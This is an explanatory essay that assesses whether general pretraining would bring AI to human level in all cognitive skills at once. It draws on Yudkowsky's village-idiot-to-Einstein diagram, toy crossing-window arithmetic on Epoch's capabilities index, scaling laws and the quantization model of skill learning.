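# The argument that general pretraining brings AI to human level in all cognitive skills at once

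## The claim and where it comes from

Today's large AI models gain most of their knowledge during pretraining, a single long training run on a huge, varied collection of text. Some people who expect a fast AI takeoff argue that pretraining improves every cognitive skill at once, so as developers scale it up, AI will reach human level in law, programming, translation and mathematics at about the same time. They also argue that the gap between weak and brilliant human performers is small, so AI will not stay at human level for long.

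If general pretraining brings AI to human level in all cognitive skills at once, employers, governments and safety researchers would have little or no time to learn from systems that are useful but limited. They would have more time if AI spent years ahead of people in some skills and behind them in others.

### Some terms

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next piece. The training procedure compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar predictions slightly better. Pretraining consists of repeating this over a very large and varied collection of text (or images, or audio). After enough examples of "the capital of France is", the model learns to put most of its probability on "Paris", even though no one labeled the text as geography.

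Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining. It can use chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward strengthens the ones that worked. Developers usually use it to teach a particular skill or behaviour, for example by rewarding a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The argument is mostly about pretraining because pretraining doesn't target any particular skill.

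A general learner is a single system that can acquire many different skills with one learning method. A child is a general learner, unlike a pocket calculator. Researchers use benchmarks to find out what a system has learned. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred school mathematics problems marked right or wrong. Anyone can use it to compare one model's result with another's.

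The human range in any one skill runs from a weak ordinary adult to the best human performer. In chess, that is from someone who knows little more than the rules to the world champion. Because "human level" covers this whole range, two people who agree on every fact about a chess program can still disagree about whether it has reached it.

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far superhuman in a short time, which in the older literature often meant hours to months. For example, a system might do the work of a competent junior accountant in March and out-invent every laboratory on Earth by May. The system has to cross the range of human ability and then keep improving after it surpasses the best humans.

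### The village idiot and Einstein

The idea that the human range is narrow predates the models now at issue. Its best-known illustration comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 blog essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky used to draw two diagrams in lectures on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to improve machines would set off a runaway process.

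The first diagram is a horizontal line with "village idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right. This is how the scale of intelligence looks to people who only deal with other people. The second diagram is a much longer line. A mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are close together near its left end, with the two humans almost touching, and the rest of the line to the right is blank.

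He puts the humans so close together because their brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he suggests that the differences between them come from minor genetic tweaks. The step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human one is far bigger. He adds that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart.

When Yudkowsky showed the longer diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that it looked wrong and that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". Yudkowsky says he was speechless. He also describes a third diagram, which Carl Shulman thought some academics had in their heads. It places mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" and Einstein at even intervals.

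In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that the scale of intelligence extends far beyond Einstein. To the right of Einstein he put computers the size of planets and Deep Thought from Douglas Adams's novels, though he concedes that this is generalising from fictional evidence. Neither diagram has a time axis, so a reader could accept his claim and still believe that AI will need fifty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

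There is also some doubt about what the line measures. Under the original post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the commenter Anna Salamon distinguished the design effort needed to build a mind from how much that mind can accomplish. She thought it obvious that the step from chimp to human is far larger than any difference between humans if the line measures design effort, since the genetic changes took so much longer to evolve. She found this less obvious if it measures accomplishment, such as technological innovation. Yudkowsky granted the distinction but doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as his commenters supposed. He said he was interested in what generates accomplishments and didn't want to rank the accomplishments themselves.

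That reply is reasonable in a lecture on the limits of human genius, but it creates a problem for forecasting. The comparison of brains is evidence about design effort, whereas benchmarks measure accomplishment, so we can't assume that two humans who are close in the first are also close in the second.

### From a diagram to a forecast

Readers soon used the diagram to argue about how fast AI would advance. The clearest example is Scott Alexander's 2017 blog essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Alexander imagines a forecaster who expects AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. The forecaster allows ten years for each step, but by any objective measure Alexander can think of, such as the evolutionary work involved, the number of neurons or the differences in brain structure, the gap between mouse and chimp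 is immense and the gap between the average person and Einstein is trivial. So for all anyone knows, he writes, AI could reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

Alexander found this very convincing when he first heard it, and wrote the essay because he had since seen data that suggested otherwise. To get a forecast like his timetable from Yudkowsky's picture, a reader must also assume that distance on the line represents difficulty and that AI moves along it at a roughly steady pace. Yudkowsky himself held a similar view about timing, and conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance.

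Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, wrote out the inference more carefully than its supporters had. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) starts from the observation that the brains of the slowest humans are almost identical to those of the smartest, and that a series of imperceptible changes could turn one into the other. Humans must therefore occupy a very narrow band in the large space of possible intelligences, and AI development "will probably cross this band of human capability in a blink". On this argument, AI won't spend years being "employable but cognitively limited", and it will be superhuman before anyone notices that it is nearly human. This will shock people, because they think of the range from village idiot to Einstein as most of the spectrum.

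Grace sets all this out to reject it, arguing that a slow thinker may be a faulty copy of the same good design. If so, an engineer can learn little from slow thinkers about how hard the design was to produce.

Her version treats capability as a single quantity. AI crosses one band of human capability, and she doesn't consider whether it might do so in law before mathematics. Yudkowsky's line and Alexander's timetable make the same assumption. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this assumption the linear model of intelligence and questions it. If every mind is a point on one line, it follows that all of a mind's skills reach human level together. Nobody in 2008 or 2015 could point to a machine whose skills had developed that way.

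### One model, many tasks

The machines of the time worked in nearly the opposite way. Engineers built each system for one job, and even a system that did its job very well could do nothing else. A chess program beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a Go program beat Lee Sedol, a many-time world champion, nineteen years later, in 2016. Machines reached human level in different skills at different times, depending on how hard each skill was for a computer and whether anyone had built a system for it.

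Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that the term "artificial general intelligence" arose as a reaction to narrow AI. By his account, people looked at a chess program that could beat Kasparov but do nothing else, called it narrow, and said they wanted an AI that could do everything.

One way to reach human level would be to build the parts separately. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thought in 2020 that this was the plan at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he describes the plan, as an outsider, as replicating a mammal's brain module by module, with researchers inventing and tuning each piece before assembling the whole. Skills would then presumably appear in the order the modules were finished.

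Branwen was writing about general pretraining. In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion adjustable internal numbers, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of a large body of internet text, it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams, solve analogy questions from American college entrance tests, and write JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked. To get it to do a task, a user typed in a few examples, and the model continued the pattern.

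The explanation for why predicting text would do that is what Branwen calls the pretraining thesis. What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, history and what other people are thinking, so a model predicts it better if it learns about these things. The training data might include a court judgment, a page of worked algebra, a recipe in two languages and some computer code, and the same training signal rewards the model for getting better at all of them. A field such as law therefore doesn't need its own research programme if the training data already covers it. This was a concrete mechanism for something that was only an assumption in the single line.

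Branwen then describes what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. He argues that once researchers have a scalable architecture that they can apply to almost anything, they need only train larger versions of it on more data. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well across many different tasks.

He admits that the case had looked weak in advance. The pretraining thesis had struck him as "logically impeccable" but also as a bit of a magic trick. Training might have required more text than exists, or the models might have kept absorbing facts and surface patterns forever without learning to reason. GPT-3 convinced him when the argument alone had not, and he knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that this would happen at the point where it did.

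GPT-3 is much stronger evidence for breadth than for the rest of the claim about human level. It clearly showed breadth, but a list of tasks that a model can do at all doesn't show how well it does each of them compared with people. Branwen himself called GPT-3 an "idiot savant of text" that did not set the record on every task. It might have been close to an ordinary adult at one task and hopeless at the next.

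Sutskever states the modern form of the claim most compactly in the same interview with Patel, where he says that with more pretraining the model "gets better at everything, more or less uniformly". But if every skill improves by the same amount, a skill that began far below human level will still be below it when the others reach it. Sutskever also thinks the picture of uniform improvement may be going out of date. Text is finite, developers have moved on to scaling up reinforcement learning, and he says the way they now use it is perhaps undoing the idea of AI that pretraining had left in people's minds.

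### Three claims that travel together

People who discuss this argument tend to conflate three claims. The first is that skills arrive together, so that AI enters the human range in law, programming and translation within a short time. The second is that AI crosses the human range in each skill quickly, for example going from weak adult to best in the world in months. The third is that progress jumps, with ability suddenly reaching a much higher level instead of growing steadily as the earlier trend suggested. The argument from general pretraining depends on the first two claims but not the third.

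AI could reach human level in all cognitive skills together, but gradually. For example, if AI matched a weak adult at everything in 2030 and overtook the best humans at everything in 2060, people would have thirty years to get used to the change.

Suppose AI crosses the human range in each skill in a week, but those weeks are scattered over half a century. Grace wrote in another post, *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), that if skills develop independently and at different rates, an AI that finally has the full human set will be far beyond human level in many of them. Her example was arithmetic, where machines had surpassed people long before 2015 without reaching human level in all other skills at the same time.

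A smooth trend can produce a result that looks sudden. Suppose AI ability rises by 10 points a year in every skill, and the human range is 2 points wide in each and starts at the same height. AI would then cross the human range in all skills at once, in about ten weeks, even though its progress had stayed steady. A real jump departs from the trend. Grace, answering a comment under her post on thinking machines, said that she was looking for cases where a technology made at least fifteen years' worth of progress in one go, and that she knew of about five. An AI could make a jump of that size in translation, from useless to bad, and still be far below the human range.

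## The premises, and a simple model of what they imply

The argument from general pretraining makes two claims, that skills arrive together and that AI crosses the human range in each of them quickly. People who make the argument seldom write down everything they are assuming, but five premises are enough to get both claims:

1. One trained system acquires all the skills.
2. Performance in every skill rises with one underlying ability.
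3. The human range begins at about the same level of that ability in every skill.
4. The human range is narrow compared with the ability that AI gains in a year.
5. No skill has to wait for something that general training doesn't supply, such as private data, feedback from action or long-term memory.

No single author lists all five premises. The list is a reconstruction from what different people wrote for different purposes, and many of them would accept some premises and reject others.

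### What the premises claim

A system that acquires all the skills would be very unlike the old chess and Go programs. One reason to expect such a system is that people learn chess, driving and law with the same brain. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that a "spark of generality" separates humans from chimps. A human brain looks broadly like a chimpanzee's but is three to four times larger, so they think a little more scale might be all today's AI needs to gain that spark. They also think the design behind ChatGPT might be too shallow for it.

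The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested another reason in *Superintelligence* (2014). Programmers had achieved great chess with a special-purpose algorithm, though people had supposed it required abstract concepts and flexible plans. In a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Bostrom speculates that general reasoning might also need only a surprisingly simple algorithm. If so, a single discovery could give AI many skills.

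Yudkowsky assumes one underlying ability when he draws a line from the mouse to Einstein. Bostrom does too when he describes a machine that first reaches parity with a human and later with the combined intellect of humanity, as if both were marks on one scale. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that anyone could list every kind of task, weight them all and add up a score, but someone else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different ranking. Still, the pretraining argument requires only that every skill improve when the underlying ability does, not that there be a true ranking of minds.

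The premise that entry points align is easy to overlook when intelligence is drawn as a single line. Yudkowsky's diagram has one mark for the village idiot. Separate marks for the village idiot's ability to translate, do arithmetic and plan a week's work could have been far apart.

The premise about narrow ranges is that they are narrow relative to the speed of AI progress, so the similarity of human brains can't establish it alone.

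The last premise is that general pretraining supplies every ingredient that human-level skill requires. Suppose a system has learned all the medicine in its training text, but good diagnosis at one hospital depends on patient records that the hospital has never published. More of the same training won't supply those records. Memory may be a similar case. Yudkowsky and Soares noted in July 2025 that chatbots had limited episodic memories (memories of particular past events), and thought some important component of general intelligence might be missing altogether. A year later the research group Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can get better at a hard task with repeated attempts. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience.

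### A toy model

Some simple arithmetic shows what each premise contributes. Suppose an AI system's underlying ability is a single number that grows by g points a year. For each skill i, AI matches a weak ordinary adult when its ability reaches the entry point hᵢ. It matches the best human performer at the exit point hᵢ + wᵢ, where wᵢ is the width of the human range.

To cross the human range in one skill, ability has to grow by the width of that range:

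time to cross skill i = wᵢ / g

Chess is a rough example. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts the human range at about 800 rating points for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion. Programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800, or about 38 points a year. At that pace, the full 2,000 points would take about 53 years. What matters to the argument is how long AI takes to cross the human range, and by that measure the range in chess was wide, however similar the players' brains were.

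The crossing window covers all the skills. It opens when AI enters the human range in its first skill and closes when AI leaves the range in its last:

crossing window = (largest hᵢ + wᵢ − smallest hᵢ) / g

The largest exit point and the smallest entry point will often belong to different skills. The other skills' ranges lie between those two points and don't affect the result.

The examples below use the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each AI model from its results on many benchmarks. In these examples, g is 15 points a year, close to the recent pace. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

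Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. GPT-5.3 Codex, released six months after GPT-5, scored 6 points higher. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. If that relationship still holds, 30 points correspond to six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long.

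### Three invented cases

Take two skills, programming and law. The human ranges in this table are invented, and only the yearly pace comes from data.

| Human range in programming | Human range in law | Time to cross each skill | Crossing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140–146 | 143–149 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 140–146 | 170–176 | 5 months | 2.4 years |
| 130–160 | 133–163 | 2 years | 2.2 years |

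The top row shows the future that people who expect a fast takeoff have in mind. If AI matches a weak adult at programming on 1 January, it will match one at law in mid-March, overtake the best programmer in late May and overtake the best lawyer in early August, about seven months after the start.

Narrow ranges don't ensure that AI reaches human level in different skills at the same time. In the middle row, the ranges are just as narrow and ability grows just as fast, but the range for law begins 30 points higher. AI still overtakes the best programmer in late May, yet for the next 19 months it does worse at law than a weak ordinary adult.

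The ranges in the bottom row start only 3 points apart, as in the top row, but each is 30 points wide. AI enters the human range in law ten or eleven weeks after it enters the one in programming, and it takes two years to cross each range. For almost all of that time, employers can use systems that are between a weak adult and the best human at both skills. So AI can enter the human range in different skills at about the same time without crossing those ranges quickly.

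Narrow ranges make it harder for AI to be at human level in everything at once. If every range is 6 points wide, two skills whose entry points are more than 6 points apart will never both be in the human range, because AI leaves one before it enters the other. If the ranges were 30 points wide, a gap slightly over 6 points would still leave most of the two ranges overlapping. Anyone who thinks human ranges are narrow and also expects a period of "human-level AI" must therefore assume that the entry points are very close together.

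The number of skills also matters, because adding a skill to the list can lengthen the crossing window but never shorten it. Suppose ninety-nine skills have ranges between 140 and 149, and the hundredth runs from 170 to 176. AI gets through the first ninety-nine in seven months, but the crossing window is 2.4 years. A supporter could reasonably reply that ninety-nine skills out of a hundred are close enough to "all", and for many purposes they would be. It depends on whether the last skill is one that nearly every job needs or one the economy can do without, such as writing sonnets.

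A different pace changes the durations but not their proportions. Fifteen points a year may already be too low. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous record was 169. The new score is above the earlier trend, but they caution that it is one data point. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it. At 20 points a year, every figure in the table falls by a quarter, and the middle window is still six times as long as the time AI takes to cross either skill.

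There is also a case for using a lower rate of 6 points a year, which is how fast models without the reasoning feature improved, according to Epoch AI. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so an argument that relies on pretraining alone can't simply assume the faster rate. At 6 points a year, the seven-month window in the top row becomes a year and a half.

### Correlation is not alignment

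If AI models that do well in one skill also tend to do well in others, that supports the premise of one underlying ability. It is not evidence that the skills will reach human level together, because each may require a different amount of that ability.

In a simple model, every AI's programming score equals its underlying ability, and its law score is 30 points lower. A weak adult scores 140 in both.

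| Underlying ability | Programming score | Law score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 130 | 100 |
| 145 | 145 | 115 |
| 160 | 160 | 130 |
| 175 | 175 | 145 |

The two columns of scores are perfectly correlated, so a researcher could predict a model's law score exactly from its programming score. Yet AI reaches the weak adult's score of 140 in programming when its ability is 140, and in law only when its ability is 170. At 15 points a year, it reaches that score in law two years later than in programming.

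The correlation is unaffected by this because it depends only on how far each model is above or below the average model in each skill. Subtracting 30 from every law score lowers the average by 30 too, so those distances stay the same. Similarly, if a mountain village is always exactly ten degrees colder than the town below it, their temperatures correlate perfectly, even though snow melts later in the village.

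The correlation between the models' scores doesn't depend on human scores either. If the weak adult's law score were 200 instead of 140, AI would reach human level in law four years later, but the correlation would still be perfect. To find out whether entry points align, researchers have to test people and AI systems on the same tasks in each skill.

The same caution applies to scores for particular fields. Epoch AI publishes a version of the ECI for mathematics, and a model might score 160 on it but only 155 overall. According to Epoch AI, this means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The comparison is with other AI models, not people. Epoch AI also scales each field's scores to the same level as the general index, so if all models lagged behind people in mathematics by the same amount, the lag wouldn't lower their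 mathematics scores.

Drawing on Susan Schneider's work, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion from philosophy in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They write that even if intelligence could be measured on one scale, a system passing the human point could be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, with the two balancing out. They compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily by the same path. They also reject the single scale, but this point is still relevant to readers who accept it.

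### Skills that grow at different rates

The model so far assumes that both skills improve at the same speed. In practice, progress might be faster in programming, where a computer can check the answer, than in law. Epoch AI allows for such differences in its study of whether AI progress has accelerated by tracking the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index separately.

To include this, give each skill its own score, which starts today at sᵢ and grows by gᵢ points a year. The human range for each skill is now a stretch of that skill's own score:

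entry date of skill i = (hᵢ − sᵢ) / gᵢ

exit date of skill i = (hᵢ + wᵢ − sᵢ) / gᵢ

The crossing window runs from the earliest entry date to the latest exit date.

Suppose AI scores 125 in both skills today and the human range in both is 140–146. If both scores grow by 15 points a year, AI enters both ranges in one year and leaves them five months later. If law instead grows by only 5 points a year, AI enters the human range in law after three years and leaves it after 4.2. This difference in growth rates alone lengthens the crossing window from five months to 3.2 years.

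The effect grows with the distance AI still has to cover. Suppose law grows by 12 points a year and programming by 15, a modest difference. If both skills start 15 points below the human range, the window is nine months. If they start 45 points below it, the window is fifteen months, because programming has had longer to pull ahead. A forecaster who thinks human level is many years away therefore needs the growth rates to be closer to equal than one who thinks it is near.

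Different growth rates can also shorten the window. In the middle case, law begins 30 points above programming. If both skills stand at 130 today, and developers concentrate on law so that it grows by 30 points a year while programming still grows by 15, AI reaches a weak adult's level in programming after eight months and passes the best lawyer after about eighteen. The window is then about ten months, down from 2.4 years. General pretraining would explain little of the change, because developers would have closed the gap by deliberately working on the lagging skill.

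Skills can grow at different rates even when they all depend on one underlying ability. Suppose that ability grows by 15 points a year and each 3 points of it add only 1 point to the law score. Law then grows by 5 points a year, as in the first example, but still depends only on that ability. Measured in points of ability, law's slower growth becomes a higher entry point and a wider human range, which now runs from 170 to 188, while the range for programming is still 140–146. The original formula gives (188 − 140) / 15, which is 3.2 years again.

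The premise that one ability underlies all skills fails when the relative order of skills changes from one AI model to the next. For instance, one developer's newest model may improve in programming but not in law, while another's does the reverse. A single number then can't track both skills.

Now suppose the ranges are aligned and narrow, as in the first case (140–146 and 143–149), but good legal work also requires a kind of long-term memory that AI doesn't yet have. Someone invents it three years after ability passes 140. By then ability has reached 185, far above the 149 needed to match the best lawyer. If the new memory works immediately, AI goes from below the human range in law to above it almost overnight.

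The crossing window in this example is three years, so the skills don't arrive together. But AI crosses the human range in law much faster than it would have if the memory had been available from the start. People who think today's systems lack something important might therefore expect a long wait followed by very fast change. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this. They suggest that one "brilliant (and also incredibly stupid)" invention might fix the deficit, but add that it might take four more breakthroughs and that nobody knows.

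### What each conclusion needs

For AI's cognitive skills to reach human level together, they must all improve with one ability, they must enter the human range at the same level of that ability, and none can depend on something else the AI lacks. The width of the human range doesn't matter.

AI can cross the human range in a skill quickly only if that range is narrow compared with a year's progress and the training includes everything the best performers rely on. It doesn't matter when AI enters the human range in other skills. The premise of a single system isn't needed either, since engineers could build a separate program for each skill and each could still go from weak adult to world champion in a few months.

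A short crossing window requires both results, and therefore nearly all the listed premises. It doesn't strictly require one system to have all the skills, because a hundred separate programs could happen to improve in step. But that would be a remarkable coincidence, whereas general pretraining gives a reason to expect many skills to improve together in a single system, because the same training improves them.

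A sudden jump follows only with the further premise that ability will at some point depart from its past trend.

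## What pretraining teaches, in what order and to what level

Two of the five premises are about training. One is that a single system acquires all the skills, and the other is that no skill requires anything general training doesn't supply. To judge them, we need to know how the training works and what a model learns from predicting text.

### One prediction at a time

A language model reads text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a stretch of text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then checks which token really came next and calculates the loss, a penalty that depends only on the probability the model gave to that token:

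loss = −log₂(probability of the token that came next)

The model's loss is 1 bit when it gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, 2 bits at 1/4 and 10 bits at 1/1024. The loss is almost zero when the model confidently predicts the correct token.

The training procedure then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, would have lowered the loss. It moves each one a tiny step in the direction that would have lowered it, then goes on to more text. In most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues, each update used the average loss over about half a million tokens, and each run had 250,000 updates.

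Suppose a half-trained model meets these three pieces of text. For simplicity, each missing piece is a single token.

| Text so far | What came next | Model's probability for it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 4183 + 2956 = | 7139 | 1/1024 | 10 bits |
| The patient was allergic to penicillin, so the doctor prescribed | azithromycin | 1/64 | 6 bits |

The average loss is 6 bits. To do better on the top line, the model has to match the verb to "keys" and ignore the nearer noun, "cabinet". There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, so the model may not have seen that sum before and will do better if it learns to add. On the bottom line, it helps to know that penicillin is an antibiotic and which other antibiotics are safe for someone who can't take it.

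If the model learns some pharmacology and raises the probability of "azithromycin" to 1/8, the loss on that line drops to 3 bits and the average to 5. If it learns some arithmetic instead and raises the probability of "7139" to 1/128, the average also drops to 5. The update depends on how much the loss drops, regardless of subject.

How often a topic comes up does make a difference. Almost every English sentence has a verb that must agree with its subject, and very few are about penicillin allergies. If the training text has a thousand sentences with such a verb for each one about penicillin allergies, saving one bit on each verb saves 1,000 bits in total, while saving 3 bits on each antibiotic saves only 3. Training pushes the model to learn both, but much harder on grammar.

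### A smooth average of uneven skills

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell very regularly as they scaled up. When the number of parameters N was the only limit, it followed a power law:

loss = (constant / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss fell slightly faster with more data, with an exponent of 0.095, so halving it takes about 1,500 times as many tokens. The models were tiny by today's standards and the exponents vary from study to study, but this regularity is a large part of why people came to think that pretraining improves everything at a predictable pace.

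They also tested the models on books and Wikipedia articles, after training them on web pages. The loss on these texts was higher than the loss on web pages by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. This is some evidence that different kinds of text become easier to predict together. But predicting a book takes thousands of skills, so the loss on books is also an average across many skills.

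The average loss alone doesn't show whether a model is improving at every skill together or learning them one at a time. Suppose a hundred skills contribute equally to a model's average loss, which falls each month by 1% of its starting value. The model might get 1% better at every skill each month, or it might go from hopeless to perfect at one skill a month and make no progress on the others. The loss curve would be the same in both cases, but after fifty months the first model would be halfway to perfect at every skill, while the second would be perfect at fifty skills and useless at the rest.

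Real models fit neither extreme, but their skills improve very unevenly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that average loss follows a smooth curve as models scale, but accuracy rises steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. They trained a separate neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from a model's earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by 2.0% on average, compared with 3.6% for the usual method of fitting one family of curves to every task.

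### Learning in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how many abrupt gains could produce a smooth average. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, such as a single fact or a small procedure, which the model either has or lacks. They call these units quanta. They also assume that models learn the units in order of how much each reduces the loss, which in the basic version depends only on how often it helps. Their remaining assumption is about those frequencies. A few units help all the time, and a very long tail of others help rarely, according to a power law:

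frequency of unit k ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

Here k is the unit's rank, counting from the most common, and α is a small positive number. Once a model has learned the first n units, its avoidable loss comes from the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1 / n^α. So each time n doubles, the avoidable loss falls by the same percentage. This is a power law of the kind Kaplan and colleagues measured, even though the model learns each unit in a jump.

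To bring in data, suppose that a model learns a unit once the training text contains τ examples in which the unit helps. If the unit helps on a fraction p of tokens, a text of D tokens contains about D × p such examples, so the amount of text needed is

D = τ / p

If τ is 1,000, a unit that helps on one token in a million requires a billion tokens of text. A unit that helps on one token in 100 million requires 100 times as much, or 100 billion tokens.

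If developers triple the amount of training data every year (an illustrative rate), they have 100 times as much after 4.2 years. So a unit 100 times rarer than another arrives about four years later. A unit 10 times rarer arrives about two years later, and one 1,000 times rarer a little over six. Two units arrive within six months of each other only if one is at most 1.7 times as common as the other.

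That condition would be very demanding. In the distribution that Michaud and colleagues infer for language, the thousandth unit on the list is about 1,800 times rarer than the first. The gap between them would be nearly seven years.

This doesn't apply directly to law or medicine, because a profession consists of many units, some very common (grammar, simple logic) and some rare (the limitation period for a claim in Saskatchewan). Michaud and colleagues say that a task should improve gradually if its units are spread out along the list, and suddenly if they are close together or if it needs only one. Professions also share many units, which should bring the dates when AI becomes competent in them closer together. Those dates could still be far apart if competence depends on the rare units at the end of the list. It probably does to some extent in most professions, because people consult lawyers,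 for example, about things they can't work out for themselves.

Developers can also change the frequencies. If they put ten times as many medical journals into the training text, medical units become more common and the model learns them earlier. But it then learns them earlier because of the developers' choice, not because of general pretraining.

### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data, a set of 500 small puzzles made from strings of zeros and ones. The opening digits of each string show which puzzle it is, and the answer is whether three particular digits later in the string add up to an odd or an even number. Each puzzle uses its own three digits. The most common puzzle appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

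The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, mostly on the common puzzles first, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. The number of puzzles the network learned from a given amount of data was also close to the prediction, but training time was further off. According to the theory, a puzzle 100 times rarer should take 100 times as many training steps, but it took only about 42 times as many. If training steps tripled every year, the wait between learning a puzzle and learning one 100 times rarer would be 3.4 years instead of 4.2.

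Michaud and colleagues built the data to match their assumptions, so the experiment shows only that smooth curves can arise in this way. As a harder test, they examined real language, using about 10 million tokens and the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. For a few tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. This could be because several units help to predict a typical token, but with enough units per token, their model of scaling can fit almost any curve. They acknowledge that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

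They then tried to find the units by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those whose training updates would change the model in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense. One, for example, consisted of places where the text continues a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, which agrees with the theory within their estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. But when they ran the same method on the puzzles, where they knew the right answer was −1.4, they got −1.1. With errors that large, the method gives little information about how rare the rare skills are.

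Later work better supports the idea that skills arrive in a definite order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 91 simple tasks about every 20 billion tokens during pretraining. The models ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from four families with different training data. One family included a model trained largely on code and another trained largely on ordinary prose. For each model, they recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed level, then compared the order of the tasks across models.

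The models learned the tasks in very similar orders. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on strings of letters and picking facts out of a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic came later still. Models mostly learned tasks that combine others after learning the component tasks. For example, a model usually learned to turn "run" into "running", and to put words in capitals, before it could turn "run" into "RUNNING".

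These results fit the premise that one underlying ability drives all skills, because a model's progress on some tasks predicts well what it will learn next. But they count against the claim that skills arrive together, since in that case there would be no stable order. The study doesn't compare the models with people, however, so it doesn't show the order in which skills reach human level. The pattern also disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured each task against the model's own best eventual score on it.

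Another objection is that the quantization model treats units as independent, when one skill may need another. A rare skill could then be learned early because it builds on common ones, or a common skill could be learned late because it needs a rare one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) explores one alternative, a "Domino" model in which a network learns skills one after another, each taking about as long as the last. With the frequencies that Michaud and colleagues infer for language, a skill 100 times rarer than another is about 70 times further down the list of skills ordered by frequency, so it would take about 70 times as much training. If training grows threefold a year, that would still take nearly four years.

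The learning behind these jumps may be gradual. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build up useful internal features while their performance stays poor, and then suddenly master the task.

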